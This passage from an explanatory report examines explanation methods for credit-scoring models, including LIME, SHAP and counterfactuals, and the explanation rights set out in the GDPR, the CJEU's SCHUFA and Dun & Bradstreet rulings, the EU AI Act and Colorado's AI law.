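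The researchers turned these answers into six measures and applied them to six explanation methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. They used four datasets, including the German Credit data, with 20 inputs on 1,000 loan applicants, and another with seven inputs on 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on the credit data, perhaps because there were more inputs to rank. They also disagreed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression, a much simpler model.

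The study could compare only two of its six methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, on gradient-boosted trees, because the other four need gradients, which tree models do not have.

They then showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the same defendant and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations differed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and the least popular method 7%. About a third of the stated reasons were that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper, and another third were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition. Intuition is a poor guide for a validator because part of the job is finding models that have learned something wrong.

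In the study, 86% of responses described either a personal rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements between explanations, but that figure comes from only 14 people who said they had met the problem in their own work. Seven had a rule of thumb, five had no method, and two tried to measure which explanation was more faithful.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the two-input example, 9 and 11 points correctly answer one question, and 15 and 17 correctly answer another. But an adverse action notice does not identify which question the lender asked. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, and letting developers control the amount of disagreement. The choice of method would then matter less, but agreement wouldn't show that the explanations are faithful, since two methods can agree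 and both be wrong.

### Lenders and applicants with opposed interests

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A developer looking for a fault in her own model is in a cooperative setting, since she wants the truth and can compare several methods until she finds it. A loan refusal is the paper's standard example of an adversarial setting. The applicant may want to contest the decision, and the bank, which produces the explanation, would prefer that she had no grounds to. A party with a motive to mislead can manipulate the explanations that tools such as SHAP and LIME produce.

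Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can choose an explanation that suits it without lying outright, because many post hoc explanations fit the same decision and nothing in the model makes one of them the true one. An outsider cannot show that the choice was wrong, and an examiner can at best check that the explanation is consistent with the decision. If she has enough access to do more, they argue, she would learn more by testing the decisions directly, as New York's financial regulator did with the Apple Card. They conclude that local post hoc explanations are "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial settings, and that a society unwilling to give the bank any discretion should require interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

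This argument is convincing for detecting discrimination but much less so for correcting errors, because an applicant can dispute a wrong entry whatever the bank's motives were. US lenders must also state their actual reasons, and someone with access to the model can check whether they have. CFPB (2025) described checking credit scoring models for compliance with ECOA as part of its fair lending supervision.

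Interpretable models also leave the lender with discretion. The lender with the four-factor scorecard could choose between two accurate pairs of reasons, but an examiner could list every option in a few minutes. With gradient-boosted trees, she would also have to consider the explanation method, how the inputs are grouped and how the software fills in missing inputs.

### Reasons as advice

Congress wanted the notices to help people improve their credit standing. Counterfactual explanations give an applicant a target, which points and Shapley values do not. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) describe the ideal counterfactual as one that changes the applicant's values as little as possible while producing a different result. They add that several are often more informative than one. The applicant with low income and high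 debt would get two, one for each problem she could have fixed.

Barocas and colleagues hold that principal reasons justify a decision by identifying what counted most against the applicant, while counterfactuals are meant to guide what she does next. If a lender refuses her largely because of something she cannot change, a counterfactual may leave that out and include something easier to change, so she never learns that she had grounds to complain. Principal reasons are therefore more useful to her for detecting discrimination.

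Both kinds of explanation name only a few factors, and Barocas and colleagues argue that their usefulness depends on four assumptions that often fail. The first is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose an applicant could qualify by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for another six months. If the lender tells him only about income and he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment drops to zero and the lender may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise instead, his length of employment also increases, so he needs less than the extra $5,000.

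The second assumption is that a lender can compare changes in different inputs by looking at its data. To find the "smallest" change, it has to decide how many dollars of income equal a year of employment. One lender may calculate 5,000 dollars from its data and another 10,000, so they may give the same person different advice. Neither figure measures how hard either change would be for that person.

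The third is that advice about credit can ignore the rest of a person's life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance should not stay in the old one just to improve their chances of getting credit.

The fourth concerns the model, which has to stay the same while she acts on the advice, but lenders regularly retrain their models. Wachter and colleagues have suggested treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if the model has since changed. The model must also respond to each input in one direction only. If it scores people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, an applicant told to stay longer could stay too long. Lenders also offer loans at different prices, so advice on how to qualify for an expensive loan may be useless to someone who wants a cheap one, and a lender could give the advice that leads to its most profitable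 product.

A lender could tailor its advice better if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but few applicants would want it to have that information. It could also offer many counterfactuals or an interactive tool, but people could reconstruct the model from enough answers, and lenders want to keep the model secret.

Barocas and colleagues propose that the law require lenders to disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to give explanations in the applicant's best interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client, and studying what people do after a refusal. Disclosure seems the easiest of these to adopt. With one sentence, such as "we compared you with applicants who narrowly qualified", the lender could tell the applicant in the scorecard example what its stated reasons mean.

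### Constraints, fixed baselines and checks

Lenders can avoid some of these problems when they build the model. Nair and colleagues argue that every credit model should be monotone where experts expect it. For example, more missed payments should never lower the estimated risk. In such a model, "age of accounts" on a notice would always mean that the accounts were too new, and the applicant with the 24-year-old account could not have received that reason.

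They tested whether the constraint reduces accuracy on 50,000 simulated card customers. A neural network with six of its ten inputs constrained had an AUC of 0.797 on new cases, against 0.787 for an unconstrained network. The unconstrained network did slightly better on the training data (0.810 against 0.807), so it had probably learned some noise. A difference of 0.01 on 5,000 simulated test cases is weak evidence that constraints help, but the test showed no sign that they hurt. Constraints would reduce accuracy where the true relationship changes direction, as it does for account age in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation.

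A lender can also fix one baseline in advance and use it for everyone. The lender then cannot vary the comparison from case to case, and a validator can reproduce every notice. The baseline still has to be sensible. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use a reference applicant with the best or nearly the best values on every input, and they suggest something like the median instead. In their example, the reference applicant has a default risk of 1.6%, the cut-off is 25%, and one refused applicant has a risk of 29.4%. Comparing her with the reference applicant explains why she is not an excellent borrower, and the main reason it gives is her short credit history. But she missed the cut-off by only 4.4 percentage points, so comparing her with people who just passed would come closer to explaining the refusal.

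As a last safeguard, the lender can check its stated reasons against the model by changing the named factor in the applicant's file and scoring her again. The US research centre FinRegLab has run this kind of test on explanation tools. If a lender names high debt as a reason but lowering the debt hardly changes the estimated risk, something is wrong with the explanation. In the two-input example, lowering the debt cuts the estimated risk from 25% to 8%, which confirms that debt mattered and shows that lower debt alone would have been enough for approval.

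But changing one factor at a time can miss reasons. Suppose that low income alone and high debt alone each gave a risk of 20%, and both together gave 25%. With a cut-off of 12%, the lender would still refuse the applicant if she fixed only one, so neither would appear decisive. The Shapley values, 10 points each, correctly show that both contributed. To find this by rescoring, the lender has to change both factors at once, and a model with 20 inputs has 190 such pairs.

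## EU data law and the dispute over a right to explanation

In the European Union, the right to have an automated decision explained comes mainly from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions about phone contracts, job applications and taxi drivers as well as loans. Unlike US credit rules, it provides no sample phrases for explaining a decision. Scholars argued for years about whether it gives people a right to an explanation, and in February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), ruled that it does.

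### The provisions in dispute

Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must provide safeguards under Article 22(3). These include at least the right to have a human intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision, but the article does not mention an explanation.

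Articles 13 and 14 require a firm to tell people certain things when it obtains their data, whether from them or from someone else. Article 15, the right of access, lets a person ask what data the firm holds about her, and the firm normally has a month to answer. Under all three articles, a firm that makes automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22 must disclose this, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and envisaged consequences for the person.

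Only Recital 71 mentions explaining a decision. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it. They help courts interpret the law's articles but create no duties of their own. Recital 71, which the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) quotes at length, gives automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. Its safeguards include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Article 22(3) repeats the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the decision, but omits the right to an explanation.

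Suppose an online lender automatically rejects an applicant. On a narrow reading of these provisions, the lender would only have to tell her that its model weighs income, debts and payment history, and that people who score poorly do not get loans. On a broad reading, it would also have to tell her that it rejected her mainly because she missed two payments last year. The scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR entitles her to that reason.

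### The scholarly dispute

Two Oxford researchers, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, popularized the phrase "right to explanation" in their 2016 paper *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They wrote for computer scientists and largely assumed that the GDPR would create such a right. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how inputs relate to predictions, so that someone could tell whether a model was less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. They expected this to be difficult for neural networks and saw it as an opportunity for research.

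Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given afterwards. In their reading, the GDPR requires only a general account of the system, under what they called a "right to be informed".

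Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi pointed out that Recital 71, which mentions a right to an explanation, is not binding, and that Article 22(3), which is binding, omits it. The omission looks deliberate, because the European Parliament had proposed putting the right in the binding text and the final version left it out. Articles 13 and 14 require a firm to provide information when it obtains the data. It has not yet made a decision at that point, so it can only describe the system.

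Article 15 was the weak point in this argument, because a person can use it after a refusal. Wachter and her colleagues replied that it has the same wording as the other two articles and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests consequences still to come. They also relied on German case law under the 1995 data protection directive, including a 2014 judgment that let SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, keep its scoring formula secret. They thought that lawmakers had failed to create a right to explanation and should do so.

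Two replies appeared in the same journal later that year. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, argued that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training. It should at least help her use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. A general description of a scoring system does little to help her use those rights.

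Selbst and Powles also rejected the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A model normally gives the same output for the same inputs, so anyone who fully understands the model and knows the applicant's data can work out why it rejected her. This argument is convincing for a points scorecard but less so for gradient-boosted trees, which an applicant could not follow even with a complete description.

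Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé reached a similar conclusion in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*. By "legibility" they meant that people should be able to understand on their own how a firm uses their data. They read Articles 13 to 15 together with Article 22, because nobody can properly contest a decision she does not understand. They also argued that a firm should not escape these duties by having an employee nominally approve the model's output, and that trade secrets should not automatically defeat a request.

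Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to explanation, even if it exists, is probably the wrong remedy. Many harms from algorithms fall on groups and are invisible in any one person's case, and most people lack the time and expertise to use an explanation. Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the right exists but protects hardly anyone. They put more hope in parts of the GDPR that make firms build better systems from the start, such as certification and compulsory impact assessments.

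The Finnish loan refusal of 2015 supports both sides of this last argument. The applicant could hardly have proved discrimination without the ombudsman's powers, but the investigation concerned one man who had asked why he was refused and did not accept the answer.

The EU's national data protection authorities took a middle position in joint guidelines finalised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, a firm should find simple ways to tell people the rationale or criteria behind a decision, but need not disclose the full algorithm. The guidelines did not settle whether the rationale had to be specific to the person asking.

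### Counterfactuals as a way around the dispute

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who had denied that the right exists, then worked with the computer scientist Chris Russell on what a firm could usefully tell people, whether or not the law required it. In 2017 they proposed the counterfactual explanation, which should help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. The firm can provide it without disclosing the model.

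To find a counterfactual, they search for altered inputs x′ that solve:

arg min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output she needs. The first term is large when the model's output is far from the one she needs, and the second is large when the altered data differ greatly from her real data. The number λ sets how much weight the first term gets.

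To put changes in different units on one scale, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide the change in each input k by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between people's values and the median value:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

For example, suppose a lender accepts applicants with an estimated default risk of 12% or less, and an applicant has a risk of 18%. In the lender's model, each extra 2,000 euros of annual income lowers the risk by one percentage point, and so does each 1,000 euros of debt repaid. She could qualify with 12,000 euros more income or 6,000 euros less debt. If the MAD is 8,000 euros for income and 2,000 euros for debt, the distances are 12,000 / 8,000 = 1.5 and 6,000 / 2,000 = 3. The search therefore returns the higher income, although she might find it much easier to repay the debt.

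The search stops short of the target if the weight λ puts too small a penalty on missing it. With risk measured in percentage points and λ at 0.125, the best solution is 10,000 euros of extra income, which leaves the risk at 13%. Removing the last percentage point would lower the first term by 0.125 but raise the distance by 0.25. With λ at 1.25, the best solution is 11,800 euros, which leaves the risk at 12.1%. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell keep raising λ until the output is close enough to the target.

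Because the distance adds up the separate changes, the search tends to alter only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short. The search can also reveal that a model uses an input that should not matter. In one demonstration, a neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test score and race. Some of the counterfactuals changed a student's race as well as the test score, so the model was evidently using race.

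### When a credit score is already a decision

A person who wants an explanation under the GDPR has to know whom to ask. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

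If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic behind the score to applicants, because it would not have counted as the decision-maker. The lender would have had to explain it but could not have done so, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

On 7 December 2023, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises the ruling. The court also treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition, which protects people even if they never invoke it.

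An applicant can therefore question the company that built the model, whereas in the United States the lender answers her questions. However, it is unclear how much a lender must rely on a score to meet the "draws strongly" test. In the German case, the national court had found that a poor score nearly always led to refusal. If a lender uses the score as one of 20 inputs to its own model, the bureau can argue that the score did not determine the outcome. The lender's automated decision would then fall under Article 22, but the lender would still be unable to explain one of its inputs.

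The *SCHUFA* ruling left open what "meaningful information about the logic involved" has to contain. The CJEU had paused an Austrian case on that question while it decided *SCHUFA*, and resumed the Austrian case in February 2024.

### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract for 10 euros a month with a customer known in court papers as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then named Bisnode, which had found her credit standing insufficient. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more than it already had.

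The company had told CK only her score and that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that she could not understand from this how the company had arrived at her score. The information also seemed to be wrong, because the score indicated very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

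The 2019 decision became final, but the company still disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the company had already done enough. CK then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose. The expert's list consisted of her data (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check her result.

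In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires. It was particularly concerned that if CK could not verify the information, any firm could send false information and the right would be worthless.

### What the court requires

The CJEU began by comparing the wording in the EU's official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use "useful" where the English has "meaningful", and the Romanian uses "relevant". For "logic", the Czech text uses a word for "procedure" and the Polish text a word for "principles". The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be useful, relevant and easy to understand.

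The court relied mainly on the purpose of the right. Article 22(3) lets a person contest an automated decision, which she cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The court therefore held that Article 15 gives her "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result in her case. The firm must tell her which of her data it used and explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to reach that result.

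The firm must do this in a concise and intelligible form. Sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or describing every step in detail does not meet this requirement. The formula on the expert's list would therefore have been too complex for CK to follow and would not, by itself, have satisfied the law. A firm also cannot refuse because its model is complicated. The CFPB took the same position on US lenders in its 2022 circular.

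For a credit assessment like this one, the CJEU suggested a simpler method, in which the company could tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the court did not use that term. As a hypothetical example, the company might write that the operator would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for three years. The CJEU did not make this method compulsory, and it left the Vienna court to decide whether it was enough.

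If the Vienna court confirms that the assessment used for the refusal differed from the score CK received, Dun & Bradstreet must also explain why.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy from the start. Austria's data protection act supported its position, since it generally denied people a right of access if this would endanger a firm's business or trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance when EU law requires the interests to be weighed in each case.

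A firm that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must leave this weighing to the data protection authority or the court. It has to submit the information to them, and they decide how much the applicant may see. Under Recital 63, trade secrets can limit access but do not justify refusing all information. Staff at data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy, so the firm does not lose its secret by submitting it.

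This procedure makes claiming secrecy less attractive. A firm with a weak claim would be inviting a regulator to inspect its model, which it could avoid by giving a decent explanation. The procedure also partly answers the Vienna court's worry about false explanations, because an authority that has the formula can compare it with the explanation, which CK cannot do. But this check only happens if someone complains and the authority has staff who can run the model.

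### Who was right, and what remains open

The judgment largely supports both Selbst and Powles, and Malgieri and Comandé. The court derived the right to explanation from Article 15, read in light of the right to contest a decision, much as they had. Goodman and Flaxman were also right that the GDPR creates this right, though they had offered little argument for it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that Recital 71 does not create the right by itself, since the judges used it only to interpret Article 15, but their main conclusion no longer describes EU law. The court did not discuss one of Wachter and her colleagues' best arguments, which relied on wording that lawmakers had dropped.

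Edwards and Veale did not dispute the law in the same way, and CK's experience supports their doubts. By the time of the ruling, more than five years had passed since a final decision in her favour, and she still had no explanation. Few people would spend so long in litigation over a contract worth 120 euros a year. Her case may help others more than it helped her, because firms and authorities now know what the law requires.

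The court did not limit which kinds of model a firm may use. The ruling, like the US duty to state reasons, therefore reduces accuracy only if a lender cannot explain its most accurate model.

It is less clear which post hoc explanations are good enough. The firm must explain what it "actually applied", so the explanation presumably has to be faithful. The court did not mention Shapley values or LIME, or say how close an approximation has to be. It also did not say which comparison group a firm should use, although that choice can change which factors rank highest.

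Counterfactuals are easier to check, but Barocas and colleagues warned that they can leave out a factor that would give the applicant grounds to complain. If a model marked CK down for both her sex and her address, and a different address alone would have changed the decision, the company could mention only her address. Under the ruling she must also be able to understand which of her data the company used, so she should at least learn that her sex was included. On a fair reading, the judgment therefore requires a list of the data as well as the counterfactual.

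### Decisions with a human in the process

The right in Article 15 is certain to apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A firm that wants to avoid it may be tempted to have an employee confirm each result. This would not help a US lender, which must give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or an automated system made the decision.

Dutch judges had considered this problem before the Austrian ruling. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes two cases that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided in 2023. In one, four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems flagged them for suspected fraud. For three of the four, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority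 to change the outcome.

In the other case, six drivers wanted to know how Uber's systems affected their work, including their passengers, fares and ratings. The court ordered Uber to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some of its automated decisions, and made a similar order against Ola, another ride-hailing company. A national court therefore applied a broad reading of Article 15 before the CJEU confirmed it.

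Regulators have enforced the duty since the Austrian ruling. In September 2025, for example, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a fine over unexplained credit card rejections. Cases are harder when an employee really considers the model's output before deciding. Article 15 of the GDPR requires information about the logic "at least" for solely automated decisions. This wording could be read to cover other decisions, but the CJEU has not extended the right to them. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap.

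### The Digital Omnibus

Lawmakers may soon change the provisions behind these rulings. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The Commission presents the package as simplification and estimates that it could save up to 5 billion euros in administrative costs by 2029.

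Article 22 now begins with a person's right not to be subject to automated decisions. The proposal would replace this opening with a list of the conditions under which a firm may make such decisions. The three existing conditions would remain, but the one about contracts would become easier to meet, because a firm could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

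EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected in March that this moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Reordering the sentences might matter little by itself, as the conditions are the same, but it would weaken the textual basis for the CJEU's view that the article is a prohibition. The change to the contract condition matters more in practice. At present, a rejected applicant can argue that an online lender didn't need to automate its decision because a loan officer could have made it. Turki reports a study for the European Trade Union Institute which concluded that Uber would have had a stronger position in the deactivation case under the new wording.

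The member states, negotiating as the Council of the EU, moved back towards the existing text. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22. In April the Council's note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) confirmed that the next draft kept the prohibition with limited exemptions.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a further draft from May, kept the easier contract condition in a recital, which allows a firm to automate a decision that a human could also have made. If several automated methods work equally well, the firm should choose the least intrusive one. This could conceivably favour a scoring model that uses less personal data, but it does not favour interpretable models as such.

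Neither the Commission's proposal nor the May draft changes the clause in Article 15 that CK relied on. If more firms automate decisions under the easier contract condition, more applicants will have the right to an explanation. The larger threat to that right is a separate change the Commission wants, which would let firms refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting her data.

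According to Turki, the trade union study warned that employers could use this change against workers gathering evidence for a dispute. The drivers in Amsterdam had obtained information this way. An applicant who wants to contest an automated refusal should be protected, because the GDPR itself gives her the right to contest it. Someone who wants the same explanation for a discrimination claim under another law would be less protected.

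The May draft is narrower. The firm would have to show an abusive intention, for example that the person made the request only to provoke a refusal and then demand compensation. But the draft also treats requests intended to harm a judicial procedure as abusive, and a firm facing a lawsuit might try to interpret this provision broadly.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* says that talks can start once the European Parliament also has a position. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that this should happen in February. So as of December 2026, none of these changes is law, and Article 22 still has its original wording.

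### The United Kingdom's version

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, and has since loosened the limits on automated decisions more than the Commission proposes to. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law in June 2025 and replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from February 2026. Firms may now automate significant decisions on almost any lawful ground for using personal data. Restrictions like the old ones apply only if a decision relies on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

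In return, the firm must always provide safeguards by giving the person information about the decision and letting her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so the rules still apply if an employee approves every result without thinking.

The binding text includes a duty to give information about decisions already taken, which resembles the missing safeguard from Recital 71. The Act does not specify how much detail the person must get. British courts may take the Austrian ruling into account but do not have to follow it. So if an online lender automatically rejects a British applicant, she can insist that a human look at her case, but she can't yet be sure of learning what would have changed the result.

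## Explanation duties in the EU AI Act and Colorado's AI law

Under the GDPR, a person can be sure of getting an explanation only if no human played a meaningful part in the decision. Two newer laws also cover decisions that people make with a model's help. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its main duties for credit and insurance models start in December 2027. Colorado's law on automated decisions starts on 1 January 2027.

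### Which financial models are high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which Annex III lists by use. Its two entries on private finance cover systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and systems used for risk assessment and pricing for people in life and health insurance. The list does not include motor insurance, home insurance or loans to companies.

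The credit entry exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. A bank could therefore use one neural network to score loan applicants and a very similar one to block suspicious card payments, and only the first would be high-risk. A customer whose card the bank wrongly blocks can't use the Act to find out why. The exemption is useful because a detailed explanation of a fraud alert would also help a fraudster avoid the next one. Under Recital 58, models for calculating the capital of banks and insurers should not count as high-risk either.

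A simple enough model may fall outside the EU AI Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and Recital 12 excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A scorecard whose points experts set by hand is therefore not an AI system under this definition. Many lenders instead derive the points from logistic regression, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those scorecards. If it doesn't, lenders have a modest incentive to keep using them.

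### Articles 13, 14 and 15

Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also write instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, describe any features that help explain its output. The article is meant to help deployers, so it gives a refused loan applicant nothing directly. It also doesn't require an interpretable model. A provider could supply gradient-boosted trees with a post hoc method such as SHAP, if the lender's staff can interpret the results correctly.

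Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A loan officer who sees only a score of 540 could hardly meet the Article 14 standard, because she cannot tell a sound score from a faulty one.

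Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life but sets no minimum and specifies no measure. The provider picks the measures, which for a credit model would probably include the AUC, and declares the results in the instructions for use.

### No rule for trading accuracy against transparency

The Act requires both transparency and accuracy but doesn't specify how much of one a provider may give up for the other. Suppose a provider has gradient-boosted trees with an AUC of 0.80 and a generalised additive model with an AUC of 0.78. Both levels of accuracy might be appropriate under Article 15, and loan officers might be able to interpret both models well enough for Article 13, though the second much more easily. The provider could then lawfully choose either.

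Two less prominent provisions come closest to addressing the choice. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to consider how the requirements interact and to strike an appropriate balance in meeting them. Annex IV requires a provider's technical documentation to include its decisions about any trade-offs it made to meet the requirements. A supervisor can therefore ask the provider in this example why it gave up 0.02 of AUC, or why it didn't. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want supervisors to require a similar justification, but the Act sets no standard for judging the answer.

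Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially recognised) is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have divided the relevant draft, prEN 18229, into one part on logging, transparency and human oversight and another on accuracy and robustness. Risk management has a separate draft, prEN 18228. This division doesn't itself establish how much accuracy a provider may give up for transparency. A standard for every kind of high-risk system is unlikely to set such a limit, because a loss of accuracy that is acceptable in credit scoring may be unacceptable in a system that ranks emergency calls.

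### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when a deployer bases a decision about a person on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects for her or affect her similarly significantly, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are excluded.

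The right applies even if a human made the final decision. For example, a loan officer looks at an applicant's score, reads her file and refuses her a mortgage. The bank might explain that her application went to the officer because her score was low, and that the officer refused it because her existing debts were too high. This seems to meet the wording of Article 86, but it doesn't tell her why the score was low. The Article doesn't expressly require the deployer to explain how the model reached its output.

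If the officer relied on little besides the score, an applicant could argue that the explanation must cover the score, since it would then be the main element of the decision. Under Recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which supports her argument. In such a case the GDPR may help her more, because under the *SCHUFA* ruling the score itself can count as an automated decision.

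The deployer does not have to explain a decision until someone asks, and Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer. The article gives no right to correct data or to have the decision reviewed. EU or national law can also make exceptions to the right to an explanation.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. People can use the GDPR for fully automated decisions and, from 20 November 2026, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive for most consumer loans. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the Directive entitles the consumer to a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, and to a human review. The Directive doesn't cover mortgages, so Article 86 will probably matter most for mortgages and for life and health insurance, where a human usually takes part in the decision.

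### The postponed start and the banks

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, mainly because the technical standards were late. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, including credit and insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

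The postponement covers the duties in Articles 13 to 15 and the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on that classification, so applicants probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either. The Act also exempts systems already in use when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. It is unclear when retraining a model counts as a change in design.

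The European Banking Authority (EBA) compared the Act with EU banking and payments law in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines, though it expected banks to need some effort to combine the two sets of rules. The Act lets banks meet parts of some duties, such as quality management and the monitoring of systems in use, by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them, but it makes no such allowance for the duties in Articles 13 to 15.

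### Colorado's 2024 act and its replacement

Colorado passed its first AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. The law would have required a firm that used a high-risk system as a substantial factor in an adverse decision to disclose the principal reasons for the decision, how far and in what way the system contributed, and the type and sources of the data. The consumer would have been able to correct wrong data and appeal, with human review of the appeal if technically feasible.

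No firm ever had to comply with Colorado's original AI law. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, and the AI company xAI sued. According to the National Law Review, xAI and the state's attorney general then jointly asked a federal court to pause enforcement, and the court did so on 27 April 2026. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

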